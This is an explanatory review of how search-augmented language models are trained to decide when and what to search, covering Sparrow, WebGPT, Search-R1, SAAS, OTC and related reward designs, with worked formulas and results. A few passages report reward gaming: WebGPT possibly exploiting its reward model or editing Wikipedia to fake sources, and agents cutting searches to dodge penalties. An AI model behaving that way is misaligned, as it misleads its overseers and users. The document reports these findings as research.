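| Rule | Extra work for the model | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Always search | None | Every turn |
| Likelier label | Scoring two short labels | When the search label wins |
| BlenderBot 3's search step | One short output | When the output is "do search" |
| Self-RAG | One token before each sentence | When "yes" passes the threshold |
| Popularity | None, but the software looks up page views | For rare subjects |
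| LaMDA | A full draft, then one output for each query or final reply | None to four in the published example |
| FLARE | A draft of each sentence, and a second version if it searches | When a word is uncertain |
| Agreement among samples | Several full drafts | When the drafts disagree |
| Sparrow@8 | Eight replies, two queries and eight sets of scores | Two every turn |

Sparrow's developers reduced the computation needed for reranking by having the language model and the reward models share most of their layers. The rule model also processes the conversation only once for all 23 rules. But Sparrow@8 still writes eight replies to show one, and it sends two queries to Google even when the user only asks "How are you?" The score doesn't account for the resources a search uses, so reranking can avoid showing unnecessary evidence but doesn't prevent the search for it. The preference reward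 model can score a query before the search runs, so the software could in principle skip some searches.

Reinforcement learning moves much of this work from each conversation into training. *Deep Research* describes how Search-R1 uses it to learn when to search and what to search for. In Sparrow's reinforcement learning, however, the software decided at random whether to search, so even the trained agent needs at least one reply written with a search, at least one written without, and a reward model to choose between them.

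## Reinforcement learning of search and reply

Reranking only chooses among an agent's replies, while reinforcement learning makes the agent itself better at writing them. Researchers call the model in training the policy. The policy produces a run, which can be a single reply or a long series of searches ending in a reply, and the run earns a reward. Training then pushes the log-probability of each token in the run up or down in proportion to the advantage:

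A = reward − expected reward

If runs on similar questions usually earn a reward of 1.0 and one run earns 1.5, that run's advantage is 0.5, and training makes its tokens more likely. Search queries are also made of tokens, so the same method can improve them if their reward reflects what the search achieved.

### Learning to browse

Nakano and colleagues gave WebGPT ten commands. It can search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll down or up, return to the top, go back, or quote a passage. The other two commands end browsing, either to write an answer or to skip a question that is nonsensical or too controversial. After each command, the software gives the model a new summary of the question, the current page and a few other details, and the model has no other memory of earlier steps. If it chooses to answer, it writes from the question and the passages it quoted.

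The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues trained the final reward models on around 16,000 of the 21,500 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. In reinforcement learning, one episode covered a whole browsing session and the answer, which the reward model scored at the end. The reward for an early query therefore depended on an answer that might come nearly 100 commands later. After each session, the software added 15 short episodes in which the policy only wrote an answer from the same quotations. This roughly halved the experience the policy needed.

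The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Nakano and colleagues also penalized the policy for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the imitation model. If the imitation model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.4, the penalty for that token is proportional to log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. Without such a penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates because its training data included none like them.

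A simpler way to use the reward model is to have the imitation model write 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, but preferred the policy trained with PPO to the imitation model only 58% of the time. These percentages correspond to reward-model score gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so reinforcement learning achieved less than half the gain. Combining the two methods was hardly better than taking the best of 64 alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers, produced without reinforcement learning, to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

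Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- Sixty-four attempts use far more computation than one.
- The web is unpredictable. With many attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model judges what it found with the benefit of hindsight.
- The reward model had mostly seen answers from imitation models and best-of-n sampling, so a policy trained with PPO may have found it easier to exploit.
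- Reinforcement learning has settings that need careful tuning.

Nakano and colleagues add that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would explain why sampling 64 of them helped so little. The comparison also favours best-of-64 because it ignores the computation each answer requires. They did find reinforcement learning useful when less computation was available for each reply.

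The WebGPT paper also warns that the reward can encourage the model to pick convincing sources over representative ones, because raters see only the quotations it collected. If the browser had been able to fill in forms, the model might have discovered by chance that it could create a reliable-looking source by editing Wikipedia, and training would probably have reinforced this. The paper considers the actual risk very low because WebGPT could only search and follow links.

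### Sparrow's self-play

Sparrow's episodes are much shorter, because Glaese and colleagues treated each statement in a conversation as its own episode, with a reward at the end. A query and the reply that follows it are therefore two episodes with separate rewards.

The policy plays the User, Sparrow and Search Query roles, with a different prompt for each. If a statement is valid and its reward is high enough, the software adds the extended conversation to a buffer, and later episodes can continue it. Conversations stop at 12 statements. They start from Reddit questions, human conversations cut off at a random point, or questions for an AI generated by a language model, such as medical or legal ones. These generated questions can lead Sparrow to break its rules, and raters rarely write such questions unless the developers pay them to.

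The reward for a reply s in conversation c is

R(s | c) = P + (1/n) · Σ R_i − β · T − γ · [s is badly formatted]

P is the preference score and R_i is the score for following rule i of n. The software rescales both using their running averages and standard deviations, because the two kinds of reward model produce scores in different ranges. T is the length in tokens, β is a small constant and γ a large one, and the bracket is 1 for a badly formatted reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose a well-formatted 50-token reply has a preference score of 0.9 and an average rule score of 0.3, and β is 0.002. Its reward is 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.1. User messages and search queries receive preference scores but no rule scores.

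Glaese and colleagues included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 to stop the policy from collapsing into a single high-scoring reply. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which a network predicts the expected reward at each token.

When Glaese and colleagues rewarded preference alone, people liked the replies much more, but the policy broke more rules. Adding the rule scores and the adversarial questions reduced the violations. Unlike in WebGPT, reinforcement learning and reranking worked well together, and Sparrow with both had the best combination of popularity and rule-following. This may be because the team kept collecting comparisons from newer versions of the agent, which should keep the reward model accurate for the policy's own replies. But reinforcement learning seems to have made Sparrow less likely to respond to ambiguous questions by saying it didn't know.

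During this training, the software chose at random whether to search, so the policy trained equally on replying with and without evidence. The rewards didn't make the search label more or less likely, so reinforcement learning didn't train the policy to decide when to search.

### Credit for a query

Sparrow's preference reward model scores a search query as soon as the policy has written it, so the quality of the eventual reply doesn't affect the query's reward. Glaese and colleagues call this "myopic" and mention that the reply's reward could in principle count toward the query's reward as well.

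In this invented example, a user says that their sourdough came out flat and their kitchen is at 16 degrees:

| Query | Score of the query | What the search finds | Score of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| why does sourdough bread fail to rise in a cold kitchen | 0.9 | A shop selling heated proofing boxes | 0.2 |
| sourdough 16 degrees | 0.3 | A baker's table of rising times by temperature | 1.6 |

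Sparrow's training would favour a longer query that looks better over a plain one that leads to a much better reply. The preference reward model's score is often a reasonable guess at a query's usefulness, but if it consistently underrates a certain kind of query, the policy cannot learn to correct the error.

Giving the query the reply's reward would fix this but add noise, because the plain query would get a low reward whenever the policy misread the baker's table. Working out how much each step contributed to a reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as runs get longer.

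*TRACE* (2026), a method that estimates the credit for each turn, includes a case in which an unpolished query found the answer. A rambling 64-word question asked which brand claims that no other maker uses its construction method. The agent pasted the whole question into the search engine, and a snippet in the results contained the brand's name. This search received a credit of 5.48, and the next two turns received 0.06 and 0.

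### Rewarding only the final answer

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy without human preferences. The policy writes out its reasoning, then either sends a query or gives its answer. After a query, the software inserts three passages and the policy reasons again, until it answers or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Because the policy chooses between searching and answering, this reward trains the search decision, which Sparrow's reinforcement learning did not train.

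The reward reaches the queries through the advantage. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, the policy attempts the same question several times, and attempt i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of five attempts are right, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. Every token that the policy wrote in a right attempt has the same advantage of 1.22, including those in its queries. This reinforces a clumsy query that found the answer, but also a pointless search in the same attempt. If all five attempts are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the answer reward. PPO, which Jin and colleagues used for their main results, estimates the expected reward at each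 token, so the advantage can vary within an attempt.

The passages need different treatment because the policy didn't write them. Leaving out PPO's limit on each update and the KL penalty, the loss is

L = −Σ I_t · A_t · log p_t / Σ I_t

where p_t is the probability the policy gives to token t, and I_t is 1 for tokens it wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. Without I_t, a right answer would train the policy to generate the web text it had just read, and a wrong answer would train it to make that text less likely, even if every sentence in it was true. A query may have ten tokens and its results several hundred, so these unwanted updates could easily swamp the useful ones.

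Excluding retrieved tokens raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. This gain may overstate the effect, because switching the same model from PPO to GRPO, with retrieved tokens still excluded, lowered its score almost as much, to 35.0%. The other three models scored about one percentage point higher with GRPO than with PPO. Jin and colleagues report that GRPO learned faster but could collapse late in training.

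The table shows average scores on the same seven sets. The two rows with reinforcement learning show results from the better of two starting models, one with instruction training and one without.

| Method | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| One search, then an answer | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 | 43.1 |

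Comparing the last two rows suggests that most of Search-R1's improvement depends on searching, not just on better reasoning. The smaller model without instruction training gained almost nothing on two sets of questions that require linking several facts, perhaps because it succeeded too rarely for the reward to reinforce anything. The larger model without instruction training first wrote shorter replies as it dropped filler text, then longer ones as it searched more often. Rewarding only right answers can also make a model search more than it needs to.

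Each training question requires many searches, which would be slow and expensive on the live web. Search-R1 trained on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *REDSearcher* uses a local simulation of the web for its reinforcement learning experiments, with the necessary evidence scattered among many distracting documents. But every question has an answer in the collection, so the policy is never trained to conclude that the evidence doesn't exist.

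### Rewards along the way

*PiCA* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer can also reinforce redundant searches and wrong intermediate conclusions. According to *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026), much of the work after Search-R1 changed the search environment or the reward but still gave every token in a run or turn the same advantage.

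Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, added rewards for the queries themselves. Their prompt encourages the policy to split a complex question into as many as three smaller ones. An answerability reward measures how similar in meaning each query is to the top three documents it finds. A decomposition reward checks that the smaller questions together cover the original without repeating each other. The total is

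R = R_answer + β · (1 − R_answer) · ½ · (answerability + decomposition) + format reward

The factor (1 − R_answer) makes the query rewards count only when the answer is wrong. If β is 0.3, answerability is 0.8 and decomposition is 0.5, a wrong answer still receives 0.195 before the format reward is added. Among failed attempts, those with better searches therefore receive higher rewards. Petcu and colleagues first tried a plain weighted sum, but it penalized right answers that came from imperfect queries. They also adjust β during training so that the query rewards matter more while the policy is doing badly.

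With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average score on Search-R1's seven datasets rose from 31.2% to 36.7%. Asking the policy to split questions without the new rewards gave an average of 32.2%. The improvement was not consistent. In a separate comparison, the query rewards hurt performance on Natural Questions, where splitting is rarely useful. A version that started from an instruction-trained model averaged 30.3%, compared with 33.6% for the equivalent Search-R1 model. The answerability reward is also imperfect, because a document can closely resemble a query without answering it.

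Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested more directly whether credit needs to go to the right query. They built 14,000 questions with a known set of supporting passages for each step. One question was which dynasty the father of Burma's king from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search found passages that identify the king as Naratheinkha and give Narathu's dynasty, but not the one showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father, so it covered two of the three steps.

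Huang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways. The table shows the word overlap (F1) between its answers and the reference answers on seven standard datasets.

| Who gets credit for new evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (answer reward only) | 51.25 |
| The whole run | 52.64 |
| The query that found it | 54.34 |
| Queries at the same step, with the credit shuffled between runs | 52.22 |

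About two thirds of the 3.09-point gain disappeared when the credit went to the wrong queries. The total credit was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that matching credit to queries matters.

When Huang and colleagues gave credit for evidence only on questions where attempts earned different answer rewards, the score was 54.02. It fell to 52.07 when they gave the credit only where all attempts earned the same answer reward, which leaves GRPO nothing else to learn from. The policy apparently benefits from learning which search helped even when the answer rewards already distinguish better attempts from worse ones, although both restrictions also reduced the total amount of credit.

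With credit for queries, the policy found all the necessary passages for 167 of 1,200 separate questions, up from 142 with the answer reward alone. It made only slightly more searches, 2.55 per question instead of 2.45. Its answers were not consistently better for a given amount of evidence, so the credit did little to improve how the policy used what it found.

Most real questions don't come with labelled passages. Other methods therefore compare how likely the model finds the known right answer before and after each search:

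credit_t = log p(answer | after search t) − log p(answer | before search t)

If a search raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.40, its credit is log 20, or 3.0. A second page confirming the same fact receives little credit. *BiCAA* (2026) combines this kind of reward with a backward-looking one, which measures how much less predictable the policy's next step becomes when a search is removed from the record. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) calculates the probability from only the question and the retrieved documents, leaving out the policy's queries and reasoning. This presumably stops the policy from getting credit for writing down a lucky guess.

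Better credit assignment doesn't guarantee better queries. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compared four policies, each trained with a different credit assignment method, with the untrained model, which wrote each query from the search history. Three of the four had lower recall than the untrained model, meaning that their queries found less of the relevant material. One of the methods, GiGPO, gives higher rewards to steps near the end of a run, so an early search that later steps depend on may get too little credit.

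### Conversations and long replies

Nearly all of this work uses single questions with short answers that a program can check. Exact matching doesn't work for conversation, where a good reply may be a paragraph that could be worded in many ways, a question back to the user, or a refusal.

Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the reward to recorded conversations. Theirs has three parts:

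R = R_answer + 0.5 · (R_retrieval + R_action)

R_answer compares the reply with a reference answer. R_retrieval measures how much of the reference answer appears in the retrieved passages, so the policy can receive some reward for a good query even if the reply is poor. R_action is 1 if the policy correctly chooses between answering, asking for clarification and declining, and −0.5 otherwise. Only INSCIT has labels for this choice, so R_action applied only to that collection.

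The table shows what each part contributed for a model with 7 billion weights. TopiOCQA has short answers, while INSCIT and CORAL have longer ones. The last column shows how a language model judged the meaning of the answers.

| Reward | TopiOCQA, F1 | INSCIT, F1 | CORAL, F1 | CORAL, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.0 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 43.0 |
| Answer and action | 37.8 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 44.7 |
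| Answer and retrieval | 39.5 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| All three | 40.3 | 30.1 | 28.9 | 46.8 |

On CORAL, the full reward increased F1 more than sevenfold but raised the judge's score by only 3.8 points. A short answer shares few words with a long reference even if it is right, so the policy trained on answers alone probably had a low F1 more because its answers were short than because they were wrong. On QReCC, where no turn calls for clarification or refusal, adding the action reward lowered F1 from 30.4 to 27.4.

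The action reward improved clarification much more than refusal. The policy asked for clarification on 83% of the turns that needed it, up from 4%, but declined to answer only 12% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1%. No user responded to the clarifying questions. The test replaced the user's original question with the policy's, which improved the answer by 5.8 F1 points.

With a 3-billion-weight model, the method of Lupart and colleagues, whose reward relies on rewritten versions of each question, did better than that of Mo and colleagues (29.4 against 25.2 on TopiOCQA). With 7 billion weights, the method of Mo and colleagues was well ahead on TopiOCQA (40.3 against 30.6), slightly ahead on INSCIT and about level on QReCC. Rewrites may help most when a model has trouble following the conversation on its own.

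In both projects, the policy answers one turn at a time in a conversation that somebody else has already had, so it never has to deal with a misunderstanding caused by its own earlier reply. Sparrow's self-play did continue from the policy's own statements, but each reward still covered only one statement.

The rubric rewards of Shao and colleagues suit long replies to single questions better than a reference answer does. Like GRPO, they depend on differences between attempts. A criterion that every attempt meets adds the same amount to every score, so it does not affect the advantages. After each round, the software therefore removes criteria on which all attempts scored the same and keeps those on which scores varied most.

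Reinforcement learning raised their 8-billion-parameter agent's average score on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6 over the full training run, which took 27,000 GPU hours. The largest gains were on questions about scientific literature (72.3 to 88.3) and health (38.1 to 52.8). Some scores stayed flat for a long time before they rose, so a short experiment might have missed the improvement. The agent also learned to choose tools that suited the question. It used a search engine for scientific papers 90% of the time on the literature questions, while web search and browsing made up about 55% of its tool use on a test with more general topics.

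Search-R1 averaged 14.9 on the same four tests. Part of that gap arises because it doesn't cite sources, which one of the tests scores, and because it uses an older and slightly smaller model. Training on long answers carried over to short ones better than the reverse. An early version of Shao and colleagues' agent, whose reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, improved from 58.0% to 61.3% on three sets of short questions, mostly because of gains on one set that requires browsing through websites.

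None of this does much to train the policy to stop searching. In Mo and colleagues' reward, R_retrieval counts only the best query in a turn, so another search can raise it but not lower it.

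## Training against unnecessary searches

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalize searching. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after a search. Runs with a search get a higher average reward, so training keeps making searches more likely, even though the model could answer most of those questions from memory. If the model is always right with or without a search, the rewards are equal, so training doesn't make unnecessary searches less likely.

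### How searching becomes a habit

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SAAS* while training an agent with an outcome reward. By step 50, almost all of its runs included a search. They distinguish two kinds of over-searching. An unnecessary search looks up a fact the model could have given without searching, while a redundant search comes after the agent has found enough evidence. The share of redundant searches rose throughout training and approached 50%.

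Tang and colleagues tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward when the agent searched. The number of searches dropped sharply, but accuracy stayed below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. The agent had learned to avoid the penalty by skipping searches it needed. If such a penalty also applies to wrong answers, it does the most harm on hard questions. When every attempt at a question is wrong, the one with the fewest searches gets the highest reward, so training discourages searching where the model most needs it.

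A fixed rule also goes out of date, because a question that needs a search early in training may not need one later. The share of training questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

### Questions with no answer

Searching is least useful when there is nothing to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others assume something false, such as that tigers lay eggs. The rest leave out something essential, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia means the country or the US state. The right response to all of these is to abstain, which here includes pointing out the problem or asking for clarification. The other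 half are similar questions that do have answers, such as how many cubs a tiger has.

Nine language models answered the questions with and without a search engine for Wikipedia. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes in relative terms, as a 24.0% increase and a 12.8% decrease.

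Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounts for most of the drop in abstentions. It abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%. (The nine models' individual figures without search average 53.6%, so the published 54.7% also seems slightly too high.) Most of these models were already poor at abstaining, and search made them a little worse.

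One reason is that few documents state that something is unknown or untrue, the same problem that led GopherCite to answer that Red Bull gives you wings. Xie and colleagues had a language model label the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer. Models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when they found only documents indicating that there was no answer, but 16% to 20% of the time when they found only documents that seemed to support one. Differences between the questions may explain part of this gap, since a myth with its own debunking page is probably also easier to recognise from memory.

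Allowing more searches soon stops improving accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 57.4% of all the questions correctly without search, 60.9% with a limit of three searches and 60.1% with a limit of nineteen. Xie and colleagues also took correct responses from six models and checked how many of the searches each response had needed. The models had made an average of 0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough.

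### What a correct reply costs

To combine accuracy and cost in one number, Xie and colleagues define tokens per correctness (TPC):

TPC = Σ (g + 0.25 · x + 500 · s) / number of correct replies

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads (including search results), and s is the number of searches. Correct abstentions count as correct replies.

Suppose a model reads 200 tokens and writes 150 when it answers a question without searching, for a total of 150 + 50 = 200. With two searches, it reads 2,200 tokens and writes 250, for a total of 250 + 550 + 1,000 = 1,800. Over ten questions, it gets five right without searching, for a TPC of 2,000 / 5 = 400, and eight right with two searches per question, for a TPC of 18,000 / 8 = 2,250.

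The charge of 500 tokens per search looks far too low. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as generating about 8,300 tokens. The reply with two searches would then count as about 17,500 tokens, so TPC understates the cost of heavy searching for a developer who pays for each search.

Even with the low charge, search doubled the average TPC of the nine models, from 382 to 765. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points and its abstention fell by 1.2 points, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

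When six of the models searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia, their average TPC rose from 733 to 2,607, while accuracy fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.1%. Xie and colleagues conclude that models search more when the results are bad, though longer pages could also explain part of the increase in TPC. With live web search, the models answered the most questions correctly (72.3%) but abstained the least (46.5%).

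To test how earlier turns in a conversation affect later ones, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to eight questions before a fixed final question. The model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable final question if the earlier ones had answers, while abstention held steady or improved slightly if they didn't. The cost per correct reply rose with the length of the conversation in every case, no doubt partly because the model had more text to read. They call the model's tendency to continue the pattern of earlier turns a snowball effect.

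They also tried several remedies that need no training. The table shows averages for six models.

| Remedy | Correct answers (%) | Correct abstentions (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Telling the model that it may abstain | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Showing it examples of good abstentions | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Having it first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
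| Adding ten made-up documents per question that say it can't be answered | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

The prompts worked better than the extra documents, which may have ranked too low in the search results to reach the models. Showing the models examples raised their scores by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 1.8 points on answerable ones. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, this is a net improvement when more than about 12% of users' questions have no answer. But the models still failed to abstain on more than a third of the unanswerable questions, and Xie and colleagues suggest that solving the problem may require changes in training.

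### Rewarding fewer searches

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, assume that for each model and question there is a smallest number of searches that leads to a right answer. Their method, OTC, multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that depends on the number of searches, m. With PPO, the factor is

cos(π · m / (2m + c))

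where c is the maximum number of searches, which was 4. A right answer earns 1 without a search, 0.87 with one and 0.71 with two. In the example at the start of this section, a search that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% is still just worth making, because 0.70 × 0.87 is 0.61. A second search that raises accuracy to 75% is not, because 0.75 × 0.71 is 0.53.

GRPO makes several attempts at each question, so OTC can compare them. If n is the fewest searches in any right attempt so far, and n is above zero, the factor simplifies to

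sin(π · m / (m + n))

This value is 1 when m equals n. If the best correct attempt used one search, an attempt with two searches scores 0.87. If n is zero, the cosine formula applies.

Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by the reward for searching less, so a wrong answer gets no reward however few searches the model made. When they added the two rewards instead, the model raised its total reward by searching less without getting the answer right.

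They compared OTC with Search-R1, whose reward counts only right answers. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Model and algorithm | Correct, Search-R1 (%) | Correct, OTC (%) | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, PPO | 40.3 | 35.5 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3 billion weights, GRPO | 40.4 | 44.4 | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7 billion weights, PPO | 44.9 | 44.6 | 3.28 | 1.04 |
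| 7 billion weights, GRPO | 39.9 | 44.4 | 1.70 | 0.99 |

The larger model with PPO made less than a third as many searches as Search-R1, with almost no change in accuracy. However, it correctly answered 6.5% of the questions that Search-R1 got wrong and failed on 6.9% that Search-R1 got right. The smaller model with PPO lost nearly five points of accuracy.

All four agents ended up close to one search per question. An agent that searched only when necessary should average well below one, because models can answer many of these questions from memory. At least some of the agents may have learned to search once for every question. The larger model trained with GRPO did seem selective, averaging 0.43 searches on TriviaQA's quiz questions and 1.22 on MuSiQue's harder ones.

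IKEA, another method from 2025, adds a bonus to the reward for a right answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the formula, in which s is the number of searches:

- k₁ · (1 − s / s_max) if the answer is right
- k₂ if the answer is wrong and the agent searched
- 0 if the answer is wrong and the agent didn't search

IKEA's developers set k₁ to 0.6, k₂ to 0.05 and s_max to 3. A right answer therefore earns a bonus of 0.6 from memory, 0.4 after one search and 0.2 after two. The small reward for a failed search encourages the agent to keep searching when it doesn't know the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) explains that the training data also balances questions the model can answer from memory with questions that need a search.

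The version of IKEA with 7 billion weights averaged 0.91 searches per question and answered 50.1% correctly, while Search-R1 averaged 1.85 searches and answered 45.0% correctly. On Natural Questions, this version of IKEA averaged 0.59 searches on questions within its knowledge and 0.89 on the rest, so it could partly distinguish between them. The version with 3 billion weights averaged 1.00 and 1.02, so training had reduced its searches without teaching it which ones it needed.

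Some later methods change how the reward treats extra searches. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) bases part of the reward on how much the number of searches varies among right answers to the same question. If every right answer took two searches, there is no evidence that fewer would be enough. The method also trains the model to memorize facts it retrieves, so it needs fewer searches later. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which covers tools in general, sets a budget based on the number of calls the task is known to need and penalizes only calls above it. It uses a separate reward to catch missing calls. This approach requires knowing the right calls in advance, which is rarely possible for open questions.

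### Testing the model's memory during training

SAAS instead checks what the model knows as training goes on. The model attempts each question eight times, four times with search switched off and four times with it available. The software then sorts the question into one of three groups:

- If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, the question needs no search.
- If none of them is right but an attempt with search available is, the question needs a search.
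- In all other cases the result is unclear, and the software applies no search penalty.

The basic reward is the F1 word overlap with the reference answer. If the answer matches perfectly, the software subtracts 0.05 for each search on questions that don't need one. On questions that need a search, it subtracts 0.05 only for each search beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt.

The table compares the rewards for a right answer under the three methods.

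| Searches | OTC with PPO | IKEA | SAAS, no search needed | SAAS, one search needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

OTC with PPO and IKEA lower the reward for every search, even a necessary one. OTC with GRPO adjusts the penalty to the question, but a single lucky guess from memory sets n to zero, and every later search on that question then lowers the reward. SAAS is less vulnerable to lucky guesses because it requires two right answers out of four. But its count of the fewest necessary searches still depends on a single attempt, which may also have been lucky.

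Even a penalty of 0.05 per search can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards when it computes advantages. If four right attempts on a question that needs no search used 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, their rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. When every attempt is right, only the number of searches changes the reward, and it affects training as strongly as a difference between right and wrong answers would.

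Tang and colleagues therefore train the agent on the F1 reward alone until its performance stops improving, and then add the search penalty. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of searches then fell from about 2 to below 1, while F1 dipped slightly before levelling off.

The table compares SAAS with the same training without the search penalty, with results averaged over seven sets of questions. The last two columns show how often the agent searched when it could answer the question from memory.

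| Model | Correct, no penalty (%) | Correct, SAAS (%) | Searches, no penalty | Searches, SAAS | Unnecessary, no penalty (%) | Unnecessary, SAAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 | 100 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 | 100 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 | 100 | 47.5 |

Without a penalty, all three agents searched on every question they could have answered from memory. SAAS reduced this to about half of those questions.

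Tang and colleagues say that SAAS reduces searching without compromising accuracy, but their results show a small loss. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed about the same on TriviaQA (73.9% and 74.0%) but fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on the harder questions of HotpotQA, so some of the eliminated searches were probably useful. For a chat assistant, cutting two-thirds of searches may still be worth losing 1.5 points of accuracy.

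### Searching too little

The opposite mistake, under-searching, is answering from memory when a search was needed. It is harder for users to notice because a confident reply looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

Training against unnecessary searches can easily lower accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied the SAAS penalty from the start of training, the 3-billion-parameter agent made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, but its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they used only the untrained model's knowledge to judge which questions needed a search, accuracy was 42.8%.

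These differences are probably real but may be less precise than they look. When SAAS required three or four correct answers from memory before penalizing searches, instead of two, accuracy fell to 43.7% and 43.0% respectively. A stricter requirement should mean fewer penalties, and so bring accuracy closer to the 46.5% of the agent with no penalty. Tang and colleagues suggest that the stricter settings judge questions less reliably, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the drop.

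In IKEA, too, training that reduced searching lowered scores. A 3-billion-parameter version trained only on questions the model could already answer made 0.49 searches per question and scored 43.3%, against 48.4% when trained on a balanced mix of questions it could and could not answer. Removing the 0.05 reward for failed searches also made the agent search less and lowered its average score. The published average is 43.2%, but it seems to include a score of 21% entered as 0.21. Correcting this gives about 45.8%.

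One safeguard is to delay the penalty, as SAAS does. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) separates accuracy from efficiency when training an agent that works with images, so that the agent learns to do the task before it learns to limit its tool calls. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the problem's difficulty. In its mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, OTC lost accuracy, while *AdaTIR* gained 6.6 points on one competition and used 44% fewer tool calls. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two problems.

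Efficiency rewards don't always reduce accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) used OTC's reward to train a model that checks scientific claims. Tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and accuracy rose by four to five points on two tests. Shorter runs may have left less irrelevant text to confuse the model.

Some methods instead encourage more searching. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, ReZero rewards an agent for trying another search. Whether a reward or a penalty makes sense depends on whether the agent tends to give up too early or search too much. The right balance also depends on the use. Xie and colleagues point out that stopping early is fine in casual conversation, but longer searches can be justified in medical diagnosis if they make an error less likely.

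### Asking the user

When a question is ambiguous, searching and answering from memory can both be wrong, so the agent also needs the option of asking the user what they mean. If half the people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the US state, an agent that picks one meaning will be wrong half the time, however many pages it reads. In the test by Xie and colleagues, models with search abstained on only 22% of such underspecified questions.

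*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 questions. Each describes a little-known person or thing using only features it shares with a more famous one. The agent can search, answer, or question a simulated user, who knows the distinguishing details but replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

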